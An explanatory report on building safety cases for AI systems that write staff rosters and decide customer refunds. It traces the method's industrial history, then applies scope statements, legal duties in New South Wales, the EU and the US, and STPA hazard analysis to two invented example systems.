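# Safety cases for AI systems that make workplace and customer decisions

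## What a safety case is and which decisions it covers here

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write them, especially in Britain, and a regulator or an independent assessor then checks them for flaws. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its equipment projects, repeats the military standard's requirement that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

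Safety cases were introduced in response to industrial accidents. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and with them the duty to produce a safety case (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of six industries). Chemical plants followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site in 1974 and a toxic release occurred at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. From 1984, British manufacturers had to write a safety report on their major hazards (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). The offshore oil industry did not adopt safety cases until after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's public inquiry was to require a safety case for every installation (Thompson and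 Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*), and regulations made this law in 1992.

Safety cases have since spread beyond plants and vehicles. Between 2011 and 2016, British hospitals tried them on clinical pathways, the routes that patients take through care. THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* describes this as the first documented attempt. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This report covers more ordinary systems: software that writes staff rosters, screens job applicants or decides whether a customer gets a refund. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a similar system, which evaluates tenders for a government.

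This report uses two invented systems as examples, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. The scheduler writes weekly rosters for a chain of 60 shops. Each shop has 40 hourly staff and about 200 shifts a week to fill, so the system assigns about 12,000 shifts a week among 2,400 people, or about five each. The refund agent decides 10,000 customer refund requests a month, and it can pay up to $200 or refuse a request without a person's approval.

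### Claims, argument and evidence

*Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors in Britain, divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is an assertion that its author can show to be true with appropriate confidence. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, along with the assumptions it needs.

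Suppose the chain claims that the scheduler never leaves anyone with less than 11 hours between shifts. The argument might be that a separate program computes the gap between each person's consecutive shifts before a roster goes out and blocks any roster in which a gap is too short. No roster with a short gap would then reach the staff, whatever the scheduler proposes. The evidence would be the program's code, its test results and a year of rosters.

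All of that evidence could be sound and the claim still false, because shop managers swap shifts by hand after the check has run. The tests would not reveal this, but someone reading the argument might notice that the step from "the program passed this roster" to "people worked this roster" needs an assumption nobody has defended. This is the main reason to write the argument down. Authors often draw it as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation, but ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any notation and to check whether the logic holds.

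### How it differs from a checklist, a risk register and an audit

A compliance checklist records whether an organisation has done what a rule requires. Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, gives the classic example of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, where a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam, which an inspector can tick off. The chemical regulations of 1984, by contrast, left each manufacturer to work out what could go wrong at its own site and to demonstrate adequate controls. Cullen's reason for the change was that major accidents often result from several factors coinciding, so the next one is unlikely to resemble the last.

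Cullen acknowledges that rules have real advantages, because people know what the law requires and a breach is easy to prove. Wilkinson reports that many people credited Britain's detailed power press regulations of 1965, backed by active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. A minimum rest period is a good rule of this kind, but it doesn't help an employee whose message about a hospital appointment the scheduler misread. A safety case requires the chain to anticipate that kind of error, whereas a checklist covers it only if whoever wrote the rules thought of it.

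A risk register lists each risk, how likely and how serious it is, who owns it, and what they are doing about it. Engineers keep a similar record, the hazard log, which ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* describes as a live record of what the project decided, when and why. A safety case draws on such a list but must also argue that the list is complete enough and that the controls on it work. Hospitals are an example of what happens without this argument. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Patient safety*, their registers and incident reports produce a lot of data but often an incomplete picture of the risk.

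An audit compares what an organisation does with what it said it would do. It can confirm that the chain reviews 50 refused refunds every month, as its policy states, without checking whether 50 is enough to reveal a problem among 10,000 decisions.

A safety case can still become mere paperwork. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan with 14 people aboard, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review, which ONR reproduces in part as a warning, found that poor cases like this one were written only for compliance, and that auditors looked at process and ignored substance. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal. The nuclear industry evidently still has the problem, since ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026)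 announced new guidance meant to turn cases back into documents that operators use.

No one has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation built on them works better than regulation without them, and they point out that aviation has extremely low accident rates even though aircraft certification does not require a safety case. Industries adopted the method because it seemed clearly better to state the reasoning than to leave it implicit. That is a fair reason, and for now it is the only one available for using safety cases with AI systems that decide refunds and rosters.

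### The working vocabulary

Six terms do most of the work in any safety case.

| Term | Meaning | In a roster | In a refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Damage to a person's health, income, rights or access to a service | An assistant falls asleep driving home | A customer goes without $80 that the retailer owes |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to harm if certain other conditions are present | A published roster with seven hours between a late and an early shift | A valid request stands refused, with no route to a person |
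| Failure mode | A particular way in which a component or system can go wrong | The system reads "can't do Tuesday" as "can do Tuesday" | The system takes the delivery date for the order date |
| Safety goal | What the system must never do, or must do only below a stated rate | Never publish a gap of less than 11 hours | Refuse valid requests only below a stated rate |
| Operating domain | The range of inputs, users, conditions and actions for which the case holds | The 60 shops, their hourly staff, rosters of one week | Written requests about the retailer's own orders, payments up to $200 |
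| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the controls are in place | A manager swaps shifts by hand after the check | A wrongly refused customer gives up and never appeals |

Designers can control hazards, but whether a hazard leads to harm can also depend on things outside their control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a widely taught method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear plant, where engineers cannot control the wind or move the nearby city but can control whether radioactive material gets out. Similarly, the chain cannot control how long an assistant's drive home is, but it can control the seven-hour gap. A hazard must also be a state that nobody wants. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though it can end in disaster, because aircraft are meant to fly. The same reasoning applies to "employee on shift". Reversing a hazard gives the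 goal, which states what must be true instead. Leveson and Thomas call this a safety constraint, though VTT, the Finnish research centre, notes that "safety goals" would do as well.

People confuse hazards with failure modes more often, and that confusion does more harm. A hazard can arise when nothing has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars on a ferry do. Every part worked as designed. The scheduler could also produce a seven-hour gap without any failure if it checked rest periods shop by shop and an assistant worked late in one shop and early in another.

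"Acceptably" safe also needs a definition. British regulators require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, a test that Sujan and colleagues trace to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test works fairly well for fatigue. It is harder to apply to a refused $30 refund, because having a person review the refusal may cost more than $30, and the harm that matters may be the total across thousands of customers.

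### Three kinds of decision system

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) uses "AI" to mean everything from hand-written logic to search methods and machine learning. Most systems that handle rosters, applications and refunds are one of three kinds, which differ in what a safety case can assume about them.

An optimiser with written constraints takes in structured data on who works where, on what contract and at which hours, and on how many people each shop needs. It also takes in rules written as formulas and a quantity to minimise, such as wage cost. It produces a roster that satisfies every hard rule, or reports that no such roster exists. Designers often write some rules as penalties instead. The optimiser may break these, but each breach adds a penalty to the quantity being minimised. If the data and code are correct, the hard rules hold in every roster, but a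 rule that nobody wrote down has no effect.

Developers fit a predictive or ranking model to past cases instead of writing its rules themselves. The model takes the recorded features of a new case, such as an applicant's work history or a customer's earlier claims, and outputs a score. The decision depends on both this score and a threshold that someone sets. For example, a score of 0.72 passes if the threshold is 0.7. Some of these decisions will be wrong, so the safety case has to cover error rates and who is harmed by the errors.

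In a language-based system, a large language model reads free text and produces the decision, or the text or actions that carry it out. The input can be anything a person can type, so the operating domain no longer has an obvious boundary. The output may be a polite refusal, or a command that makes other software pay $45. Lee and colleagues observe that classical safety cases assume a predictable system, in which the same inputs give the same outputs, whereas the behaviour of these models varies with the wording of the prompt. The owner also often rents the model from a supplier, which may change it without notice.

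The refund agent is language-based. It reads the customer's message and the order record, then pays or refuses the refund. The scheduler comes in two versions. One is an optimiser that uses structured data such as contracts, forecasts and the availability that staff enter on a form. The other is a language-based agent that reads what staff write to their manager ("mum's back in hospital, can't do lates this week") and writes the roster itself. Both versions serve the same shops and the same 2,400 people, so any difference between their safety cases comes from the technology.

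### What "safety" covers

There is a reasonable objection to using the word "safety" for harms as different as a tired assistant, a refused $80, a week with half the usual hours and a reactor fire. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to invent structured safety cases, remark in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms, but they keep to the classical sense themselves. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the word is narrower still and means only nuclear safety. Using the word broadly also carries a practical risk. Haddon-Cave complained that poor safety cases gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and a case that has to cover every grievance about a roster could easily do the same.

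In system safety, the school of engineering that Nancy Leveson did much to shape, stakeholders define the losses to be prevented. Rising and Leveson (2018) describe safety as "freedom from undesired and unplanned loss events", without mentioning injury. Leveson and Thomas count as a loss anything of value that stakeholders find unacceptable to lose, from human life to sensitive information and customer satisfaction. Stakeholders must name these losses before the analysis starts. They can also rank them, and because every hazard traces back to a loss, the ranking applies to hazards too and keeps minor ones from drawing attention away from serious ones. Anyone who still dislikes the word "safety" can use "assurance case", the wider term for the same form applied to any property, such as fairness.

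Exhaustion hardly needs the wide definition, because it is damage to health. British employers have had a general duty since 1974 to protect the health, safety and welfare of their staff, and Cullen reads that duty as reaching well beyond physical conditions. Lost income and unfair refusal do need the wide definition, and Dobbe's account of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best argument for it. The authorities, who used a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and there were suicides, though no machine had physically harmed anyone. Even the classical sense of safety is broader than it looks, since Bloomfield and Rushby want it to cover any unintended consequence that harms the system's environment, and a customer waiting for a refund is surely part of that environment.

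The reply is weaker on who counts as a stakeholder. Leveson and Thomas allow management, government regulations or customers to define the losses. A chain that asks only its managers will probably put wage costs and unfilled shifts at the top of its list. Its safety case could then be flawless even if the roster wears people out.

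## Defining the decision, the people affected and the legal duties

The first step is to write a scope statement, for which one page is usually enough. It names the decision, the system's authority, its inputs and permitted actions, the people it affects, and who can override it and how long they have to do so. Every later claim depends on this statement. For example, reviewers cannot judge the 11-hour rest claim until the statement specifies whether that claim covers the published roster or the hours people actually work.

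Authority needs the most care, and it has three levels. A system that advises makes recommendations, which have no effect until a person acts on them. A system that decides subject to review makes decisions that take effect unless somebody stops them in time. A system that decides alone acts at once, and a person looks at the case only afterwards, if at all. A simple test is to imagine that the person in charge is off sick. Advice then has no effect, decisions subject to review take effect unchecked, and a system that decides alone carries on as usual.

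### Two scope statements

This is a full statement for the optimiser version of the scheduler. The times and job titles are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Which of a shop's 40 hourly staff works each of its 200 or so shifts in a given week |
| Authority | Decides subject to review. The roster goes out at 5 pm on Wednesday unless the shop manager changes or stops it |
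| Inputs | Contracts, sales forecasts, the availability that staff enter on a form, and everyone's recent and planned shifts at all 60 shops. No records of punctuality, sales or refused shifts |
| Permitted actions | Assign a person to a shift, or leave the shift empty and report it. The system cannot change contracts or pay, or decide requests for leave |
| People affected | 2,400 hourly staff, the people who depend on their income or their presence at home, and 60 shop managers |
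| Who can override it | The shop manager can change any shift, and the area manager can stop a whole roster. Staff can only ask |
| Time to override | The manager has from 9 am on Tuesday to 5 pm on Wednesday, while also running the shop. Staff see the roster 12 days before it starts |
| Boundary | The case covers the hours people work, including managers' edits and later swaps. It does not cover second jobs outside the chain |

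The manager officially has 32 hours to review the roster. A manager who can spare half an hour has nine seconds for each of 200 shifts, which is not long enough to check someone's rest, contract and availability. How many errors managers catch has to be measured, but with so little time per shift, the safety case probably should not rely on their review as its main protection.

The refund agent's statement can be shorter. The agent decides alone whether to pay refund requests of up to $200 and passes larger ones to staff. It reads the customer's message and the order record, but it cannot alter that record, close an account or offer credit. Its decisions affect the customers who make 10,000 requests a month and the staff who handle their appeals. Nobody can override a decision before it takes effect, but the customer has 30 days to ask for a person to review it, and the head of customer service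 can switch the agent off.

Writing this down corrects the original description, which applied the $200 limit only to payments, so the agent could have denied an $800 claim by itself. With the limit on requests, the agent can wrongly pay out or withhold at most $2 million a month (10,000 × $200).

### Where scoping goes wrong

One mistake is to assess the model without considering how managers affect its inputs and change its rosters. Their manual shift swaps undermined the 11-hour claim, for example. If managers swap one shift in 20 after the roster is published, 600 shifts a week go unchecked. Even careful managers have to make swaps to keep the shop open when people fall ill. A manager can also change everybody's roster without touching the software, by inflating the sales forecast to get an extra worker.

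Another mistake is to describe a system as advisory when people nearly always follow its advice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, give the example of software that rates job applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews each file, but may exclude or put aside the "high risk" ones before opening them. The draft counts a decision as the system's if the person who formally makes it relies significantly on the system's output. A scope statement should do the same, and record how often people change what the system proposes. If they rarely do, they may be rubber-stamping or the proposals may simply be good, so the chain needs other evidence that managers would notice a bad one.

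The third mistake is to reuse a supplier's safety case from another workplace. Suppose the supplier wrote its case for supermarkets where everyone works at a single site. Its tests of the code may carry over to the chain, but its claim about rest periods does not, because some of the chain's assistants work in two shops. SafeWork NSW, the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales, makes the general point in *Reasonably practicable* that a control which works in one setting may not suit another, because the layout, the workers' skills or the way they do the job may differ. The employer also keeps the legal responsibility. The Australian law firm Holding Redlich advises in *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026) that an employer must be able to explain how a system works and why it is set up that way, and cannot leave this to the supplier.

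### Whom the case must convince

Several of the laws below require a risk assessment, though none requires a safety case. Once its new duties start, New South Wales will in effect require a risk assessment for any algorithm that allocates work. The EU AI Act will require one for high-risk systems from December 2027. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires one from companies such as delivery apps, and California requires one from larger businesses that automate significant decisions about people. The inspectors and officials who enforce these laws are therefore likely to read any safety case, as are the managers who must act on it.

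### New South Wales and the "reasonably practicable" test

New South Wales passed its Digital Work Systems Act in February 2026, adding a duty to the state's existing safety law. A business must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that the allocation of work by a digital work system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. According to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, an article by the law firm Mallesons, New South Wales was the first Australian state to regulate these risks specifically. The Act defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or an online platform. Parliament removed "software" from the definition because of worries that it would cover email.

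Both versions of the scheduler fit this definition. The refund agent mostly falls outside the duty, which protects workers, not customers. But it arguably allocates work when it sends staff large claims and appeals, and a queue that fills faster than they can clear it could harm their health.

Section 21A tells the business to consider whether allocating work in this way creates or results in:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
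- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discriminatory practices or decision-making.

The list does not name fatigue, but Holding Redlich's *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026) gives automated scheduling that ignores fatigue or breaks as an example of what the vague terms may cover. Another of its examples is a rostering system that keeps giving the less desirable shifts to one age group or cultural background. The list does not cover a week with half the usual hours, unless the cuts fall unlawfully on one group. A chain that considered only the four listed harms would therefore overlook lost income.

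The bill does not specify what "consider" involves. Holding Redlich reads it as requiring a risk assessment, and warns that a business that cannot show it assessed the four risks may be in breach even if nobody has been hurt. No court can have tested that reading, because the duty has not started. The firm expects inspectors to ask whether the employer assessed the effects on workers' health, decided on controls, and checked that the controls work. A good safety case would answer all three questions, which is a practical reason to write one even though the Act does not require it.

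The "reasonably practicable" test is close to the British one. According to SafeWork NSW, an employer first works out what can be done about a risk, then whether it is reasonable to do all of it. The employer weighs how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the employer knows or ought to know about the risk, and which remedies are available and suitable. It considers cost last and, as in Britain, can reject a remedy on cost only if the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. The employer's own ability to pay is irrelevant, and one that cannot afford a reasonable control should stop the activity.

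The 600 hand-made swaps a week show how the test works. If nobody checks them for a year, some will almost certainly leave short gaps between shifts. Few of these will lead to an accident, but an exhausted assistant could die driving home. The chain ought to know this because fatigue is a familiar hazard. In July 2026, FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* also reported new guidance from Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, that introducing or changing AI at work may create or change safety risks.

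The chain could run its existing rest-period program on every swap, or it could send managers a memo asking them to count the hours. SafeWork NSW ranks engineering controls above administrative ones such as a memo, and says that choosing a weaker control only because it is cheaper is unlikely to pass the test. Suppose extending the program has a one-time cost of $40,000, or about $17 for each of the 2,400 staff. It is hard to call that grossly disproportionate to even a small chance of death, so the chain should extend the program.

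Suppose someone proposes that a fatigue specialist also spend an hour on every roster, at $80 an hour. For 60 shops, that would cost $4,800 a week, or about $250,000 a year. If the specialist would find little that the program misses, the chain could reasonably decline, and its safety case should record why.

The main duties have not yet started. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that only the provisions for writing guidelines have started. The government must publish these guidelines, which concern a new power for union officials who hold entry permits, at least a month before the rest of the Act starts. In February, Holding Redlich advised instead that only the union power has to wait for the guidelines and that the duties could start at any time. On either reading, the government still has to set a date, and by early December 2026 it does not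 appear to have done so. The opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election.

The older general duty still applies to the chain in the meantime, and Mallesons notes that many commentators think it already covered algorithms. Once the new power starts, a union official who suspects a breach will be able to require reasonable help to inspect the scheduler, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, puts the maximum penalty for the most serious breaches of safety duties at about A$2.3 million, ten years in prison, or both. Other states may follow, since a national review of safety law has called for an AI strategy that covers work allocation, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by Australia's union federation, the ACTU.

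### When the EU AI Act treats a roster as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including certain ones in employment, credit, and life and health insurance. The British law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the rules will apply to a system already on the market by that date only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A scheduler that the chain buys in 2026 and does not substantially modify could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

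Task allocation is high-risk when it is "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The Commission's draft counts punctuality, reliability metrics and performance ratings among these. It excludes systems that rely only on neutral, external criteria tied to the job, such as a forklift permit, distance from a delivery address, or the availability workers enter in a scheduling tool. One of its high-risk examples is a retail scheduler that ranks staff by no-shows, refused shifts and managers' ratings, then gives the highest-ranked people the most important shifts.

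Ordinary shift scheduling is therefore not high-risk as task allocation. The optimiser in the scope statement uses contracts, forecasts and availability, but no records of punctuality or refused shifts, so it is not high-risk on this ground even if it counts as an AI system. If it does count as one, it would become high-risk if someone at head office added no-show history to the inputs.

Annex III also covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, which in the Commission's reading include working time and rest periods. The draft counts a "significant change to regular working hours", but not moving a lunch break within a shift, and it gives no figure for what is significant. An assistant who usually works five shifts and gets four one week has probably not seen such a change, but one whose hours the scheduler halves for a month may well have. A cautious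 chain would cap how far the system can change anyone's usual hours, which would also protect people's income.

The language-based scheduler is harder to classify. A message such as "Mum's back in hospital, can't do lates this week" states availability but also reveals a family circumstance, and the chain would have to show that only the availability affected the roster. Even if one model read the messages and a separate optimiser wrote the roster, the Commission would assess them together. Adding a manager's approval would not change the classification, because that depends on the system's intended purpose, which would stay the same.

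Software that scores, ranks or shortlists job applicants is nearly always high-risk. The Commission exempts narrow tasks, such as booking interviews or checking a professional licence against an official register.

The list is exhaustive and does not include retail refunds. The nearest entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so the refund agent would become high-risk only if the retailer gave it a new job, such as assessing whether a customer can afford to pay in instalments. A lighter duty does apply, because people dealing with an AI system have had a right to know it since 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin. In Australia, organisations will have to disclose automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests from 10 December 2026, according to the website Shadow AI Watch, though it is unclear whether an $80 refund is important enough to count.

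For a high-risk system, the Act requires risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The supplier is responsible for much of this work. The results can be good evidence for a safety case, but the chain still has to argue that the evidence applies in its own shops.

The Commission published its draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026, so the boundaries described here could change. EU data protection law applies whatever class a system falls into, and separately requires an impact assessment where processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

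### Platform work and the American states

The Platform Work Directive covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires platforms to evaluate the risks that their automated monitoring and decision systems pose to workers' health and safety, including psychological risks. A retail chain that rosters its own employees is not a platform, so the directive does not cover the scheduler. If the chain filled empty shifts through a gig-work app, the app's operator could have duties under the directive.

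US rules differ by state. California's privacy regulator adopted regulations in 2025 that require larger businesses to assess the risks before they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people. Hiring and assigning work count as significant decisions, but retail refunds do not. The regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so the scheduler could need an assessment if managers only glance at its rosters. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring impact assessments from companies that use AI in consequential decisions, but postponed its start in 2025. Employers there should check the current text before relying on any summary.

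## Finding hazards in a staff scheduling system

Once the chain has decided what the scheduler may do and to whom, it has to work out how the scheduler could hurt those people. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as control problems in which a person or program gave a command that was wrong in the circumstances, or did not give one that was needed, often for lack of information. The analysts name the losses and hazards, set out who controls whom, list the commands that could lead to a hazard, and work out how each could come about.

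The optimiser version of the scheduler is a good first exercise. Its hazards are easy to underestimate because it reads no free text and never breaks a hard rule.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

Suppose the chain's managers and staff agree on four losses, with the worst first:

- L-1: injury or illness from fatigue
- L-2: lost income
- L-3: lost care arrangements, such as a child whom nobody can collect from nursery
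- L-4: an unstaffed shop, which cannot open or leaves someone to cope alone

Fatigue is the hazard with the best evidence, because researchers ran an experiment at the clothing chain Gap. They randomised whole shops, 15 around San Francisco and 13 around Chicago, as described in Evidence for Action's *Counting the Drawer, or Counting Sheep?* Managers changed how they scheduled staff in 19 of the 28. The changes included standard start and end times, an app for swapping shifts, and money for extra shifts when a shop was short of people, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Retail workers’ unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality*. Sales staff's own ratings of their sleep improved by 6–8% on average. That is a small effect, but the Center for WorkLife Law's *Stable Scheduling Health Outcomes Executive Summary* (2019) describes the shift towards stable schedules as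 modest too. It also reports mixed evidence on stress and money worries.

Surveys cover far more people but cannot establish cause and effect. Park, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Association between unpredictable work schedule changes and sleep disorders among wage workers*, analysed answers from 31,947 employees in Korea and 22,532 in Europe, using three questions about insomnia to identify sleep disorders. In Korea, 12.8% of those who usually heard about schedule changes on the day or the day before had a sleep disorder, compared with 5.4% of everyone else. In Europe the figures were 32.1% and 20.6%. After adjustment for age, shift work, long hours and other differences, the odds of a sleep disorder in the short-notice group were about 2.5 times as high in Korea and 1.8 times as high in Europe, and the odds rose as notice got shorter. We would expect this pattern if short notice harms sleep,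 but jobs that give little notice may also be bad for sleep in other ways. Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020), in *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, found a similar link among more than 16,000 US workers in shops and restaurants.

None of these studies counted injuries, though Park and colleagues mention their own earlier work linking unpredictable schedules to accidents at work. The inference that a bad night's sleep could lead to a crash on the drive home therefore relies mostly on general knowledge about fatigue.

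The evidence on income and care comes from surveys. Harknett and Schneider (2020), in *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health*, link unstable schedules to insecure household finances. They also link parents' unstable schedules to complicated, informal childcare and to behaviour problems in young children. Cancelled shifts look especially harmful. Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, studied workers at large US retail and food firms. Soon, a vendor, summarises their results in *What does a survey of 27,792 hourly workers say about unstable schedules*, and reports psychological distress in 64% of workers whose shifts had been cancelled, compared with under half of the rest. Many shop workers also have little money to spare. Of the Gap staff, 51% reported at least moderate food insecurity in the past month.

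Schedules like these are common. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, surveyed more than 87,000 hourly workers over seven years, many of them in five places that passed laws on scheduling. Before the laws took effect, only 45% of workers in those places got two weeks' notice of their schedules, 45% had worked a closing shift followed by an opening one, and 65% had seen last-minute changes to their hours.

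Once the losses are agreed, the analysts write the hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten, and the scheduler needs five. They also warn against the word "unsafe", because a hazard called "unsafe roster" doesn't specify what to prevent. "The forecast server is down" is a possible cause of a hazard, so the analysts leave it until step 4.

| No. | Hazard | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
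| H-1 | Someone's shifts, at one shop or several, leave too little time to rest | L-1 |
| H-2 | Someone's hours fall far below their usual level although they have not asked for fewer | L-2 |
| H-3 | Someone's shift falls at a time they cannot work, or changes too late for them to rearrange care | L-2, L-3 |
| H-4 | A shop has fewer people than the work needs | L-1, L-4 |
| H-5 | Short weeks or unpopular shifts keep falling on the same group of staff | L-1, L-2, L-3 |

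H-1 still needs a number, which depends on the fatigue limits the chain sets. H-5 raises questions of unfair allocation that need a separate analysis.

### Step 2: who controls whom

A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands. The analysts list each controller's commands and the feedback that shows their effects. Engineers usually draw this as a diagram with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback, but a table also works for a system this small.

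| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head office | Sets the sales forecast, the wage budget and the optimiser's rules | Wage costs and empty shifts, every week |
| Scheduler | Publishes the roster | Availability from the form, and everyone's recent and planned shifts |
| Shop manager | Edits or stops the draft roster, changes a shift, refuses a swap | The shop's own roster, sick calls, swap requests and complaints |

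Staff are at the bottom. They give no commands, but most of the useful feedback starts with them.

Leveson and Thomas note that setting out the structure can be enough to make a flaw obvious, as it does here. Head office shapes every roster through the budget and the rules, yet the only figures it gets back are wage costs and empty shifts. It would soon learn that a shop had nobody on the till, but it might never learn that an assistant had slept for only five hours, because complaints stop at the shop manager.

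Missing feedback can do damage even when everyone is competent. One of the handbook's examples is a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's did not, so pilots kept pressing. Stronger pedals or more training would not have supplied the missing cue. Head office managers who see only wage costs are in a similar position, and may keep cutting the budget because they get no sign that they should stop.

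Retail's unpredictability does not justify leaving head office out. Evidence for Action quotes the Gap researchers, who reject the common belief that unstable schedules are inevitable in a volatile business and say that more stable schedules can raise sales and productivity.

Governments that regulate schedules are controllers too. The US laws that Schneider and colleagues studied typically require two weeks' notice, two days more than the chain gives, and extra pay for late changes. They compared covered workers with others before and after the laws, and found that the share with two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points and the share working a closing shift followed by an opening shift fell by 8 points. Shift cancellations hardly changed. The effect on notice ranged from about 5 points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York City. Most enforcement begins with workers' complaints, but New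 York has also carried out long investigations involving thousands of workers and won large settlements. Schneider and colleagues suspect that this enforcement explains the city's better results, though they have no direct evidence. If they are right, similar commands worked better where the controller had better feedback.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Few commands are unsafe in all circumstances. Putting someone on the Monday opening shift, for example, is fine unless they closed the shop on Sunday night. Each entry in this step therefore has to state the circumstances that make a command unsafe.

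STPA distinguishes four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command that is needed, give one that leads to a hazard, give one too early, too late or in the wrong order, or keep one in force for too long or too short a time. The last type applies only to commands with a duration. It doesn't apply to publishing a roster, which is a single event, but it does apply when a manager changes someone's shifts "until further notice".

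| No. | Command | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U1 | Publish roster | Not given | The scheduler publishes no roster on Wednesday when staff have care to arrange for that week | H-3 |
| U2 | Publish roster | Given | The scheduler publishes a roster in which someone closes one shop and opens another seven hours later | H-1 |
| U3 | Publish roster | Given | The scheduler publishes a roster that gives someone far fewer shifts than usual when they have not asked for fewer | H-2 |
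| U4 | Publish roster | Wrong time | The scheduler publishes while the manager is halfway through moving people between shifts | H-4 |
| U5 | Change a shift | Not given | The manager leaves a shift as it is after the person on it has called in sick | H-4 |
| U6 | Change a shift | Given | The manager moves someone to a late shift when they start early the next day | H-1 |
| U7 | Change a shift | Wrong time | The manager cancels a shift two hours before it starts | H-3 |
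| U8 | Change a shift | Too long | The manager puts someone on late shifts to cover for a colleague, and keeps them there after the colleague returns | H-3 |
| U9 | Refuse a swap | Not given | The manager allows a swap that gives someone a tenth working day in a row | H-1 |
| U10 | Refuse a swap | Given | The manager refuses a swap when the person asking has nobody to look after a child | H-3 |
| U11 | Refuse a swap | Wrong time | The manager refuses a swap the night before the shift, a week after the request | H-3 |
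| U12 | Refuse a swap | Too long | The manager bans swaps for a busy weekend and leaves the ban in force afterwards | H-3 |

The rest-period program already blocks rosters like the one in U2, but Leveson and Thomas advise keeping such entries, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and a safeguard may not work when it is needed. The entry also records what the program is for, in case somebody later proposes to switch it off.

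Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe command as provably complete. That rules out a fifth type, but analysts could still miss some of the circumstances in which the four types occur. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which uses STPA to study how people could lose control of AI systems, acknowledges that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

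### Step 4: how it could happen

The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. Each explanation is a loss scenario, a chain of events that leads from ordinary circumstances to the hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list separate causes, such as "app slow" or "manager distracted", which hides how causes combine.

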